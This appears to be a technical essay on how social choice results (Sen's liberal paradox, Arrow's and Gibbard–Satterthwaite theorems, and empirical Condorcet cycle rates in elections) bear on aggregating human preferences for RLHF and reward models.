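Mishra adapts Sen's example to RLHF with three possible outputs about a political party, X. Output 1 is that the party is fascist, output 2 is that it is not, and output 3 is that its agenda is too complicated for either label. Rater A ranks the outputs 3, 1, 2 and rater B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra concludes that respecting individual preferences here is inconsistent with the Pareto condition.

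These rankings don't produce the conflict in Sen's theorem. Mishra lets B decide both between outputs 1 and 3 and between outputs 2 and 3, but the theorem needs two raters who each have a say. Letting A decide between outputs 1 and 3 makes no difference, because both raters prefer output 3 to output 1. B then puts output 2 above output 3, so output 2 wins. Since output 2 is B's favourite, no other output is better for both raters, and the Pareto condition holds.

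Sen's original rankings do give a contradiction. Output 3 takes the place of "nobody reads", output 1 of "Prude reads" and output 2 of "Lewd reads":

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Rater B | 1 | 2 | 3 |

B now wants a definite verdict and prefers "fascist". If A decides between outputs 3 and 1, output 3 beats output 1. If B decides between outputs 2 and 3, output 2 beats output 3. Both prefer output 1 to output 2, which completes the cycle. So the mistake is in Mishra's illustration and doesn't affect the theorem.

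Even the corrected version is a strange example of a personal choice. Sen meant a decisive person's two options to differ only in something private to that person, like the colour of their walls. If a model gives everyone the same statement about party X, the difference between "fascist" and "it's complicated" isn't private to either rater, and it's hard to see why either should decide it alone.

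Another of Mishra's examples fits better. A student using a chatbot in a classroom doesn't want to encounter language they consider racist. That choice is about what one user sees. To represent it, the options have to specify which user gets which response, as they do for Ada and Ben. When everyone must get the same response, no two options differ for only one person, so minimal liberalism doesn't obviously apply.

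### Trading a right away

Allan Gibbard, who had published his theorem on misreporting a year earlier, replied to Sen in 1974 that people can give up their rights when using them would leave them worse off. Prude might agree to read the novel if Lewd agrees not to, and both would be happier with the result.

Suppose Ada and Ben start from "Ada's only", which they both prefer to what free choice gives them. If Ada switched her assistant's explicit fiction off, Ben would switch his on. The result would be "Ben's only", which Ada likes less than "Ada's only", so Gibbard's rule treats her right as waived. If Ben switched his on first, Ada would switch hers off, which also leads to "Ben's only". He likes that less than "Ada's only", so the rule treats his right as waived too. Neither right then rules out "Ada's only", and Gibbard proved that a rule of this kind never leads to a contradiction.

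This works well if Ada and Ben have made an agreement. But an aggregation rule infers the waiver from their rankings, and Ada may never have agreed to anything. She would also still prefer to switch off the setting on her own assistant, so the provider would have to lock it. The provider could easily do this technically, but forcing explicit fiction on a user who doesn't want it is a poor way to respect her choices.

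### Rights as freedom to act

Robert Nozick, also writing in 1974, objected to making rights part of a collective ranking at all. In his account, people's rights fix certain features of the world, and the group chooses only among the options that remain. If Ada switches explicit fiction off and Ben switches it on, "Ben's only" is the one combination left, and the group has nothing to decide. A developer could follow this approach by letting each user's settings exclude some responses and using the reward model to rank the rest. The Pareto condition would then apply only among the responses those settings allow.

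Robert Sugden, in *Liberty, Preference, and Choice* (1985), counts himself and Nozick among those who think Sen's theorem rests on a misleading description of liberty. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) support this criticism with a counterexample, which Pattanaik and Xu retell. Two people each choose a white or a blue shirt. This table gives their preferences, with person 1's shirt listed first:

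| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | White, white | Blue, blue | White, blue | Blue, white |
| Person 2 | White, blue | Blue, white | White, white | Blue, blue |

Neither knows what the other wants, and each cautiously wears white to avoid their worst outcome. But person 2 would rather have worn blue while person 1 wore white, and those two outcomes differ only in person 2's shirt. If person 2 is decisive over that pair, the rule must not choose "white, white". Yet both people chose their own shirts without interference, so it seems wrong to say that anyone's right was violated.

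If both had instead gambled on getting their favourite outcome, person 1 would have worn white and person 2 blue, even though neither person's ranking had changed. An aggregation rule that uses only rankings can't reproduce both results, so it can't replace letting people choose.

Pattanaik and Xu attribute the contradiction to the breadth of Sen's condition, which lets a decisive person rule out an option even when many others are available. A weaker condition would give people a say only when the two options they are decisive over are the only ones available. This would remove the contradiction from Sen's example, which has three options, but Prude would lose his say as soon as Lewd could read the book too. The weaker condition would also do little to protect users of a language model, because a prompt almost never has just two possible responses.

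Gaertner and colleagues instead describe a right as a set of permitted actions in a game. Ada may change her own settings, and nobody else may change them for her or punish her for her choice. In the simplest version, her right is respected if nobody takes a forbidden action, whatever the outcome. Pattanaik and Xu doubt that this is always enough, because some rights depend on motives. For example, an employer may dismiss an employee, but not for practising a particular religion. Similarly, a provider might be entitled to remove a feature because it costs too much, but not in order to punish the people who use it.

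In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) accepts part of this criticism. He distinguishes the "process aspect" of liberty, being in charge of a choice, from its "opportunity aspect", being able to get what one would choose. He agrees that his original condition captures only opportunity, but denies that attending to process removes the paradox. If Ada and Ben are both free to choose their own settings, Ada switches hers off, Ben switches his on, and both like the result less than "Ada's only". The game describes their freedom better than Sen's condition does, but its outcome still violates the Pareto condition.

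### Preferences about other people's affairs

One could instead question whether the unanimous preference for "Ada's only" over "Ben's only" deserves any weight. Ada holds it because she wants to keep explicit fiction from Ben, and Ben holds it because he wants Ada to have explicit fiction. If we count only what each wants from their own assistant, they no longer agree, and "Ben's only" is a reasonable result. In his original paper, Sen suggested that liberty may ultimately depend less on rules for collective choice than on people developing values that respect each other's personal choices.

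The conflict also depends on how much people care about each other's affairs. Suppose that Ada and Ben both cared first about their own assistant and considered the other's only to break ties. Free choice would again produce "Ben's only", and each would have the setting they wanted for their own assistant. Every other combination would make at least one of them worse off, so the outcome would satisfy the Pareto condition. The same argument applies to any number of users.

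Sen (1996), in *Rights*, suggests that the paradox should affect how we interpret "preference" and "unanimity". This matters for data collection because a rater who marks one response as better might mean "I would like this answer" or "people should get this answer", and a plain comparison doesn't distinguish the two. A developer who wanted to discount preferences about other people's affairs would have to ask raters about them separately.

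But discounting all such preferences would go too far. If someone asks for help in harassing Ada, she has good reason to care what their assistant writes. A developer therefore needs to decide which choices are personal before giving anyone a say over them, and the theorem doesn't help with that. Even in Sen's example, Lewd's seemingly private choice to read the book affects Prude, who gets his least favourite outcome instead of his favourite, in which nobody reads it. Whether that matters depends on whether being upset by another person's reading counts as a harm.

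In 1999, Sen proposed letting personal liberty and unanimous preferences limit each other, and finding out which trade-offs people themselves would endorse. He argued that comparing how strongly people feel doesn't resolve the conflict. Ada has a claim to control her assistant because it is hers, and that claim would be just as strong if Ben felt more strongly about the assistant than she did.

### A separate model for each user

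Personalised models look like an obvious solution. *Mission Impossible* (Habib, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites Sen's theorem as one reason no single policy can satisfy every cultural group, and its alternatives include expert models for particular groups. Mishra also recommends aligning models with specific groups of users.

Habib and colleagues' main argument is simpler than Sen's. Each group finds each response either acceptable or unacceptable, and if no response is acceptable to all groups, no single policy can satisfy them all. (Habib and colleagues assume only that the groups disagree about some response, which isn't enough, because another response might be acceptable to everyone.) Separate models avoid this problem if each group judges only the responses it receives.

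In that case, they also avoid Sen's paradox. *A Model for the Capability Approach* sketches a formal version of independence in which each person has a separate world and can change only that world. If users care only about their own worlds, giving each of them their favourite response respects every personal choice, and there is no other outcome that everyone would prefer. In the earlier necklace example, rater 1 would get A, rater 2 B and rater 3 C. Their majority preferences would still form a cycle, but choosing the responses this way doesn't require a majority ranking.

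Separate settings alone don't make users' outcomes independent. If the personalised models share a reward model, one user's labels can still change what another user gets. If a whole group shares one model, its members still have to settle their disagreements, and none of them has a personal say over the common response.

Personalisation doesn't prevent the paradox when users care enough about what others receive. Ada and Ben face it even though they have separate assistants with separate settings. In their case, the paradox requires each of them to care more about the other's assistant than about their own. Habib and colleagues' argument has the same gap, because a group might find it unacceptable for a model to give certain answers to anyone.

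With many users, much weaker concerns about other people's choices can create the same conflict. Suppose 1,001 people each gain 1 point if their own assistant flatters them, but lose b points for every other user whose assistant does the same, perhaps because flattered people make worse colleagues and voters. Each person is better off switching flattery on, whatever the others do. If everyone does so, each gains 1 point and loses 1,000 × b. If b is greater than 0.001, they would all prefer that no assistant flattered anyone.

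The problem in this example looks more like pollution than nosiness, since each person's contribution is small and everyone suffers from the total. If the developer respects every personal choice, the result is an outcome that all the users dislike. A ban on flattery gives them what they unanimously prefer but takes away their control over their own assistants. Following Sen's suggestion, the developer could ask users whether they would accept a limit that also applied to them. If they all agreed, their agreement would justify the ban much better than a waiver inferred from their rankings.

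## How often should we expect aggregation to fail, according to theory?

Arrow's theorem guarantees only that aggregation fails for at least one profile of rankings. If 100 raters each put three responses in strict order, there are 6¹⁰⁰ possible profiles, a number with 78 digits. A developer needs to know how common the failures are. That depends on which rankings raters tend to hold, so every figure below rests on an assumption about those rankings.

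### Cycles among three responses

The usual starting point is impartial culture, the assumption that each rater independently picks a ranking uniformly at random. With three raters and three responses, this makes 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles equally likely. A cycle in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A needs at least two votes for each preference, or six in all. A ranking can contain at most two of these preferences, so each rater must supply exactly two votes. Only A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B contain two, and each must appear once. There are six ways to assign these rankings to the three raters, and the opposite cycle adds another six. So 12 of the 216 profiles (5.6%) contain a cycle.

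More raters make cycles slightly more common. Five raters produce one in 540 of 7,776 profiles (6.9%), and as the number of raters grows the share tends to

1/4 − (3/2π) × arcsin(1/3) ≈ 8.8%.

The arcsine comes from the correlation between raters' votes on different pairs. Under impartial culture, a rater who prefers A to B has only a one-third chance of preferring B to C, so the three majority margins have a pairwise correlation of −1/3. With many raters, the margins follow a normal distribution, and the formula gives the chance that all three have the same sign.

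Extra raters don't make cycles less likely under impartial culture, because the population is evenly split on every pair and there is no clear majority for a larger sample to reveal. With 1,000 raters, a typical result is about 516 to 484, and cycles arise from these narrow leads.

Even a moderate lean in the population changes this. Suppose raters choose their top response with odds of 4:2:1 for A, B and C, then choose their second from the remaining two with the same relative odds. Three raters then produce a cycle 2.5% of the time, and 101 raters less than 0.1%. Liu and colleagues instead drew at random the shares of the population that hold each of the six rankings, and about 6% of the draws gave a cycle. None of these figures is an estimate for real raters, whose rankings may be far from random.

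### Would another pairwise rule do better?

The 8.8% applies to majority voting. *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem* (2020) describes a long line of research that began with Guilbaud's work on majorities and extends such calculations to other rules. The aim is to show that any rule satisfying Arrow's independence condition produces cycles fairly often unless it is close to a dictatorship or has some other serious defect.

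The mathematician Gil Kalai found a way to do this in 2002. A rule that satisfies Arrow's independence decides each pair separately, so with three responses it consists of three functions: f for A against B, g for B against C, and h for C against A. Each function takes the raters' votes on its pair, written as +1 or −1, and returns +1 or −1. The result is a cycle exactly when all three outputs are the same, so

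chance of a cycle = ¼ × (1 + E[fg] + E[gh] + E[hf]),

where E is the average over all profiles. (The bracket equals 4 when the outputs are the same and 0 otherwise.)

Kalai then wrote each function as a weighted sum of simpler pieces, known as its Fourier expansion. Some pieces are a single rater's vote, some are the product of two raters' votes, and so on. For each group S of raters, let f̂(S) be the weight that f gives to the product of their votes. Because a rater's votes on two of these pairs have a correlation of −1/3,

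E[fg] = sum over all groups S of (−1/3)^(size of S) × f̂(S) × ĝ(S).

Suppose the rule is balanced, meaning that each response in a pair wins half the time. Then f has no constant piece, and the squares of its weights add up to 1. E[fg] can't be lower than −1/3, and it reaches −1/3 only if f and g have the same weights, with nonzero weights only on single raters. A rule that never cycles needs all three averages to be −1/3, so f must be a weighted sum of individual votes. Changing one rater's vote changes f by twice that rater's weight. Since f is always +1 or −1, each weight must be 0, 1 or −1. The squares add up to 1, so only one rater has a nonzero weight, and because the weights are the same for all three pairs, that rater decides all of them.

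This proves Arrow's theorem for balanced rules. The same argument shows that if cycles are rare, the averages must be close to −1/3, so nearly all the weight is on single raters and the rule is nearly a dictatorship.

"Nearly" refers to the distance between two rules, which is the share of profiles on which their results differ. Suppose a rule for eleven raters follows rater 1 on every pair unless all ten others disagree with rater 1. On any one pair, this happens in one of every 1,024 profiles, so the rule differs from rater 1's dictatorship on at most 0.3% of profiles. It can cycle only on those profiles, because rater 1's own ranking never cycles.

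*A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* (Mossel, 2009) removed the restriction to balanced rules. Without it, a rule can avoid cycles without being a dictatorship if it divides the responses into blocks and fixes the order of the blocks in advance, as in one of Qiu's examples. Within a block of two, the rule can use any method to choose between the responses. Within a larger block, it must follow one rater's ranking or its exact reverse.

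For three responses, suppose a rule satisfies Arrow's independence and is at a distance of at least ε from every rule that never cycles. Its chance of a cycle then has these lower bounds:

- Kalai, for balanced rules: a constant times ε.
- Mossel, for all such rules: exp(−C/ε²¹), where C is a constant.
- Mossel again, with n raters and ε below about 0.28: ε³ / (26 million × n³).
- Keller (2010), in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*: ε³/50,000 or a fixed constant, whichever is smaller.

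Before this work, Arrow's theorem implied only that aggregation fails with probability at least 6⁻ⁿ, the chance of drawing a single bad profile, which is negligible for any sizeable group. The bounds of exp(−C/ε²¹) and ε³/50,000 don't depend on the number of raters, so adding raters can't reduce the probability of failure to zero.

An example shows that Keller's cubic bound is nearly the best possible. Suppose a rule always ranks B above A. It also ranks B above C and C above A, but reverses either of these two rankings if a very large majority of raters disagrees with it. Each reversal happens on a share ε of profiles, and a cycle occurs only when both happen at once. Raters who prefer C to B are less likely to prefer A to C, so cycles occur on only about ε³ of profiles, apart from a logarithmic factor.

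But these bounds are too small to predict how often aggregation will fail. The fixed constant in Keller's theorem is exp(−C′ × 2^10,500,063), where C′ comes from Mossel's theorem, and Keller calls it extremely low and clearly not optimal. Mossel's version with n raters has reasonable constants, but for 100 raters and a distance of 9% it guarantees cycles on only about 3 profiles in 10¹⁷.

Mossel and others proved a more informative result, which Kalai had conjectured: among balanced rules in which no single rater has much influence, majority voting has the lowest chance of a cycle as the number of raters grows. So 8.8% is the minimum chance of a cycle for large groups under impartial culture, unless the rule favours some responses in advance or gives some raters unusual power. Mossel also extended the general theorem to populations in which each ranking is as common as its reverse, but these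 populations are still evenly split on every pair.

### What the bounds imply for a reward model

These bounds don't apply directly to a reward model, which avoids cycles by giving up Arrow's independence condition, and they don't show how often a reward model violates that condition. Keller lists as an open problem a version of the theorem that doesn't assume independence and instead measures how far a rule is from satisfying it.

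The 8.8% minimum cycle rate gives a partial answer. When a pairwise rule produces a cycle, any ranking must disagree with it on at least one pair. A reward model's scores form a ranking, so with many raters the model must differ from each balanced pairwise rule without influential raters on at least about 8.8% of profiles.

Ordinary training with unconstrained scores and complete comparisons amounts to the Borda count, which disagrees with majority voting more often than is necessary to avoid cycles. With three responses and many raters under impartial culture, the Borda count reverses the majority on a given pair with probability arcsin(1/3)/π, or about 10.8%. Majority preferences form a cycle about 8.8% of the time, and breaking a cycle requires reversing one of the three pairs, so avoiding cycles would require reversing only about 2.9% of pairs on average.

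How much this matters depends on the size of the majorities. Under impartial culture with many raters, nearly all majorities are tiny, and reversing a lead of 516 to 484 does little harm. The earlier example, in which A beat B by three to two and training still ranked B above A, was more serious because the majority was proportionally larger.

### How often could a rater gain by misreporting?

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem likewise guarantees only that there is at least one profile in which a rater can gain by misreporting, not that such profiles are common. Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan used Kalai's bound for balanced rules to prove the first quantitative version, which covered three responses and neutral rules, meaning rules that treat all responses alike. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) extends the result to rules that aren't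 neutral.

In that paper, a rater's "manipulation power" is the chance that, when all raters' honest rankings are drawn at random, replacing this rater's ranking with another random one gives a result that the rater's honest ranking places higher. If a rule is far from every dictatorship and from every rule with only two possible winners, a randomly chosen rater who misreports at random has a non-negligible chance of succeeding.

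For four or more responses, Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, proved that a neutral rule at distance ε from every dictatorship gives some rater an opportunity to gain on at least

10⁻⁴ × ε² × n⁻³ × q⁻³⁰

of profiles, where n is the number of raters and q the number of responses. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (2011), by Mossel and Rácz, covers every rule with three or more responses. Its bound is ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ × n⁶⁷ × q¹⁶⁶), where ε is now the distance from the nearest rule that no rater can manipulate.

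For 100 raters, four responses and a distance of 10%, the bound for neutral rules is about 1 in 10³⁰. The general bound is even weaker, at about 1 in 10²⁶⁷ for 100 raters and three responses. A single bad profile among the 6¹⁰⁰ possible profiles would already give about 1 in 10⁷⁸. At a distance of 10%, the general theorem gives a stronger bound than this simple count only above roughly 400 raters.

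Opportunities for one rater to manipulate the result inevitably become rarer as the number of raters grows, because one rater can change the result only when it is close. If raters choose between two options at random, 100 raters tie 8% of the time and 10,000 tie 0.8% of the time. The rate of decline matters because large groups could ignore manipulation if opportunities fell exponentially, like 6⁻ⁿ for n raters, rather than polynomially, as ties do here.

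Under some voting rules, a successful misreport can be very hard to compute. Computer scientists had also hoped this would make those rules safe, but such hardness results usually concern the worst case. Mossel and Rácz show that if someone picks a rater at random and shuffles four neighbouring responses in that rater's ranking, the chance of success declines only polynomially. Computational difficulty therefore can't hide manipulation completely, as Isaksson and colleagues conclude for neutral rules. This doesn't show that raters often have opportunities to cheat.

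### Many responses and few raters

Most of this work assumes few options and many voters, whereas training often involves many responses and few raters. Liu and colleagues study the latter case, asking how likely a cycle is when m raters rank n responses, because only a cycle can prevent scores from matching the majority preferences.

The first step is to reduce the problem to cycles of three responses. If there are no ties and a cycle has more than three responses, comparing its second response with its last gives a shorter cycle, whichever wins. The shortest cycle therefore always has three responses.

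Now divide the n responses into separate groups of three. Under impartial culture, the groups are independent of each other, and three raters avoid a cycle in any one of them with probability 17/18. So

chance of a cycle somewhere ≥ 1 − (17/18)^(n/3),

with n/3 rounded down. This guarantees at least a 44% chance with 30 responses, 85% with 100 and 99.7% with 300. The true chances are higher, because the argument ignores all cycles that cross between groups. Similar bounds hold for any fixed number of raters from three upwards. The chance tends to one exponentially as the number of responses grows, whereas adding raters while keeping three responses never takes it above 8.8%.

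Liu and colleagues extend the result to what they call the Luce model. Each response has a positive weight λ. A rater picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. They warn against confusing this with the Plackett–Luce model, an extension of Bradley–Terry to more than two options, but the two formulas are the same. For any two responses, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry with r = log λ.

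A Bradley–Terry reward model could describe such a population perfectly, and the population's majorities never form a cycle. The cycles come from asking only a few raters. A reward model does fail to represent those raters if they are the only people whose views count, but if they are a sample of a larger public, the cycles are sampling error and the model should smooth them out. So the theorem doesn't support Liu and colleagues' broader conclusion that training with a reward model will fail to represent human preferences.

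The bound for unequal weights also weakens quickly as raters are added. Suppose no response has more than twice the weight of another. With three raters, it guarantees a 50% chance of a cycle only when there are about 29,000 responses, and with five raters, only when there are more than 16 million. If the weights all differ and the number of responses is fixed, a cycle is very unlikely with enough raters.

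The theorem requires all weights to stay between two fixed limits, however many responses there are. This allows strong preferences between two responses but no clear favourite among many. If one response has ten times the weight of each of 999 others, a rater prefers it to any one of them 91% of the time but ranks it first only 1% of the time. The assumption might suit a thousand competent paraphrases of one answer, but it suits a prompt with a few good answers and many bad ones much less well.

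### Why one cycle somewhere means little

A hundred responses form 4,950 pairs. If the majority preferences contain a single cycle of three responses, a reward model can match the majority on all but one pair, but this still counts as a failure in Liu and colleagues' theorem.

Impartial culture produces many more cycles than that. With three raters and a hundred responses, on average one in 18 of the 161,700 possible triples forms a cycle, or about 9,000. The proportion is the same with only three responses. The chance of finding at least one cycle rises towards certainty as responses are added because there are more triples, not because the raters disagree more.

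A cycle among poor responses may not affect users. Suppose each response has a tenth of the weight of the one above it, which falls outside the theorem's limits on the weights. With three raters, the top response is a Condorcet winner at least 97% of the time, however long the list, even though a long enough list almost certainly contains a cycle further down.

For a model that gives one answer, whether a Condorcet winner exists is usually the more important question. Liu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of raters and weights within fixed limits, its chance of existing shrinks like

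n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

apart from logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. That is n^(−1/2) for three raters, n^(−2/3) for five and n^(−1) for any even number, since a tie is enough to prevent an outright winner. Sauermann had found the rate for odd numbers of raters under impartial culture in 2022, and the new result extends it to unequal weights.

The chance of a Condorcet winner falls much more slowly than the chance of a cycle rises. With three raters under impartial culture, a Condorcet winner exists about 68% of the time among ten responses, 26% among a hundred and 9% among a thousand. A cycle is very likely among a hundred responses, but one response still beats all the others about a quarter of the time.

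The formal upper bound behind the rate is too loose to give such figures. For three raters with equal weights, it stays above 100% until there are about 10³⁰ responses. Liu and colleagues' simulations support the rate at realistic sizes, with three to six raters and 100 to 400 responses. But the simulations covered only mild departures from uniform rankings. One response had up to 1.65 times the weight of each of the others, so a rater would prefer it to any given rival at most 62% of the time.

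The result also holds when nearly half the raters have arbitrary rankings and the rest follow the Luce model. With 101 raters, 49 could all put the same response first, and the chance of a Condorcet winner would still tend to zero. But the proven bound then shrinks only like n^(−1/51), again ignoring logarithms, so halving it would take about two quadrillion times as many responses.

### When does a model give mixed answers?

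Nash learning is a search for a policy that no rival can beat, using pairwise preferences instead of scores. A rival beats a policy if raters comparing one response from each prefer the rival's more than half the time. Liu and colleagues ask when this policy varies its answers and when it always gives the same one. They assume no ties and ignore the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Liu and colleagues prove that the Nash learning solution is a single response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. If one response wins 51%, 52% and 53% of its comparisons with three others, the policy always gives that response, even if the other three form a cycle. Without a Condorcet winner, the policy mixes at least three responses. Since a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows, they conclude that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences where reward-based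 training tends to settle on one response.

"Preserve" is too strong. The policy varies its answers because majorities conflict, and it has no rule that gives a minority its share. If 51% of raters prefer one response to every alternative, the policy always gives that response, whatever the other 49% prefer. Liu and colleagues also give an example in which four responses form a cycle. The policy gives three of them a third of the time each and never gives the fourth, even though two thirds of raters prefer the fourth to one of those three.

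Their prediction of mixed answers also relies on many responses being compared. They acknowledge that raters usually rank only a few and that training stops before it reaches the ideal solution. With three raters and four responses, there is a Condorcet winner eight times in nine even under impartial culture. When one exists, fully optimised Nash learning would give every user the same answer.

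## How often do cycles appear in real preference data?

The 8.8% benchmark depends on an assumption about how raters rank responses. To check it against real people, researchers need many raters who have judged the same three or more responses, because a majority cycle involves at least three pairs. Most preference datasets have only one or a few labels per pair. Even MultiPref's four raters per pair are too few to show what most of a larger population would prefer.

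Sparse labels also produce cycles by chance. Suppose 60% of a population prefers A to B, 60% prefers B to C and 60% prefers A to C, so the majority ranking is A, B, C. If a different rater labels each pair, the three labels form a cycle 24% of the time. Tossing a coin for each label would give 25%, so counting cycles in such data reveals very little about majorities.

A single rater can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, perhaps because the choices are close or because a different feature stands out in each pair. If most raters did this in the same direction, the majority preferences would cycle even though those raters agreed with each other. Arrow's theorem wouldn't apply, because it assumes that each rater has a ranking.

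Sampling noise remains a problem even when many consistent raters judge every pair. A sample may contain a cycle that the population doesn't have, or produce a ranking that has no cycle but is wrong. If 52% of a population prefers A to B, most raters in a random sample of 25 will favour B about 42% of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues (2002), in *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, drew samples from the preferences recorded in national election surveys in Germany, France and the United States. The samples rarely contained cycles, but as they point out, that doesn't guarantee that a sample's majority preferences match the population's.

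### Elections and polls

Most of the evidence on majority cycles comes from elections. *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox* (Van Deemen, 2014) reviewed the studies up to then and called the question "still unsettled". Researchers have since assembled much larger collections of data. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) used surveys of voters in 59 countries, and *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) used ranked ballots from public elections and a free internet polling service. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers many kinds of public ranking datasets, including sports results.

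| Data | Without a Condorcet winner | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of voters, national elections | 1 of 253 (0.4%) | Barbaro and Kurella |
| US ranked-choice elections | 2 of 538 (0.4%) | Todd and Volić |
| Scottish council elections | 14 of 1,070 (1.3%) | Todd and Volić |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 0 of 328 | Todd and Volić |
| Internet polls | 26% of 22,309 | Todd and Volić |
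| Public ranking datasets | 14% | *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* |

The 8.8% benchmark is for three options, and many of these contests had more. When many voters rank options at random (impartial culture), there is no Condorcet winner about 25% of the time with five options and 37% with seven. The US elections had five candidates on average and the Scottish ones seven, so both observed rates are far below what random rankings would produce.

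In Barbaro and Kurella's data, about 1,730 people per election rated parties or candidates on an eleven-point scale. The researchers turned each person's ratings into a ranking, with ties where the ratings were equal. Each person's ranking is therefore consistent, so any cycle must come from combining the rankings. Across all the elections, five of the 8,099 possible sets of three parties or candidates (0.06%) formed a cycle. The impartial culture benchmark would predict about 700.

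Four of the five cycles were among options that ranked below a Condorcet winner. The fifth was among the top candidates in Peru's 2011 presidential election, and it disappeared when Barbaro and Kurella reweighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups. To check for sampling noise, they also resampled each election's respondents 10,000 times. In 232 of the 253 elections, every resample had either a Condorcet winner or a tie for first place.

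Cycles occur in large electorates. *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2001) found one in a poll that asked Danish voters whom they preferred as prime minister. In the 2021 election for a Minneapolis council seat, Arab beat Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight of the roughly 10,000 voters had switched their order of Worlobah and Arab, the cycle would have disappeared. The other US case, a 2022 school board election in Oakland, had margins of 557, 299 and 46.

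The internet polls look much worse, but many of them were small. Among those with a Condorcet winner, the average poll had 33 ballots and nine options. Ties are common in small polls, and a tie can prevent a Condorcet winner without any cycle. According to Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion*, Andrew Myers, who runs the service, found a Condorcet winner in 83% of non-political polls with at least 10 votes and in 98.8% of those with at least 300. Larger polls may differ in other ways, but if voters had ranked the options at random, more votes would have reduced only ties, not cycles.

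Ties also account for more than half of the contests without a Condorcet winner in the public ranking datasets. In 8% of all contests in these datasets, an unbeaten option tied with at least one other. In another 6%, every option lost to some other option, which implies a cycle. The rates varied greatly by source. Only 37% of the contests that ranked cities had a Condorcet winner, and another 28% had an unbeaten option that tied.

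### Why the rates are so low

Real voters do not rank parties at random. Barbaro and Kurella tested whether each party or candidate was equally likely to appear at any position in people's rankings, and rejected this for 1,422 of the 1,429 parties and candidates. Even a moderate lean in voters' preferences makes cycles rare in large groups, as the earlier calculation showed.

Cycles can be unlikely even when the majorities are narrow. In a survey of 938 people about the 2017 Dutch election, the centre-left party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. D66 also beat GroenLinks. Reversing the first two results would have created a cycle, but the only strict ranking consistent with both reversals is GroenLinks, VVD, D66. About 5% of respondents ranked the parties in that order, compared with one in six under impartial culture.

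We can't assume that these rates apply to language models. Voters choosing among parties know roughly what each stands for, whereas raters may be choosing among several competent answers that differ in small ways, so their preferences could be much closer to evenly split. The number of options is also larger. Even at a rate of 0.06% per set of three, there would be about 100 cycles among a hundred responses.

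A reward model may also not follow the majority even when cycles are rare. Standard training with free scores reproduces the Borda count, and in Barbaro and Kurella's elections, 93.4% of the Borda count's winners were also Condorcet winners, although almost none of the elections had a cycle at the top.

### Cycles as a cost in training

In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) study how cycles affect a reward model's loss. A reward model computes a response's score from its embedding, a list of features, so two responses with the same embedding must get the same score.

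For responses A and B, let p be the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers A. Let q be the average of p over all the pairs that the embedding can't distinguish from this one. The excess loss is the amount by which the model's loss exceeds that of an ideal predictor that knows every p. Dong and colleagues prove that it splits exactly into two parts:

excess loss = average KL(p ‖ q) + average KL(q ‖ σ(r(A) − r(B))).

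The first part, called the embedding loss, measures the information lost when the embedding treats different responses as the same. The second part, the agreement cost, measures how far the remaining preferences are from anything a single score per response could produce. The split is exact because the model must make the same prediction for every pair in a group it can't tell apart, so the second part depends only on the group's average.

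Their example has three responses and two yes-or-no features, and it happens to fit the necklace responses. A gives a verdict without reasons, B gives a reason without a verdict, and C gives both. As before, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. An embedding that records both features loses no information, but no set of scores can match all three win rates.

If the embedding records only whether a response gives a verdict, A and C have the same embedding. A beats B two thirds of the time and C beats B one third of the time, so comparisons between "verdict" and "no verdict" split evenly. Equal scores fit this split perfectly, and no agreement is lost.

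But the conflict remains. If we draw two of the three responses at random, allowing repeats, the lowest possible excess loss is 0.038 with either embedding. This loss is all agreement cost with both features and all embedding loss with one. The raters who preferred C to A still do, but the one-feature model can't represent that preference.

### How large the cost must be

Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound that links the loss to the frequency of cycles:

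excess loss ≥ 2e + ½ × [log((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ))]² × P.

Here e is the average squared difference between p and q. P is the chance that, as seen through the embedding, three randomly drawn responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability at least ½ + δ. Each cycle's weight is the smallest q(1 − q) among its three pairs. The bound assumes that the model's predictions are no further from ½ than the win rates it is given.

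The second term comes from the same contradiction as in the necklace example. The score leads that would match the win rates add up to at least three times log((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)), but the model's score leads must add up to zero, so its errors must add up to the whole difference. Spreading the errors evenly over the three pairs minimizes the total squared error, and the loss grows at least in proportion to squared error. For the necklace responses with both features, the bound gives an excess loss of at least 0.012, about a third of the true figure.

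The bound holds in only one direction. The agreement cost can be positive without cycles, as with the earlier raters who split 60 to 40 between a ranking and its exact reverse, so it doesn't measure how often cycles occur.

As an embedding becomes more detailed, the embedding loss tends to fall, and the guaranteed minimum for the agreement cost rises because the embedding reveals more of the cycles. Dong and colleagues conclude that the most detailed embedding may not be the best, but this doesn't follow for the best achievable fit. If a larger embedding keeps all the features of a smaller one, as their theory assumes, freely chosen scores don't have to depend on the extra features, so the best fit is at least as good as with the smaller embedding. More detail can still cause overfitting when data are scarce, but that would happen even without cycles.

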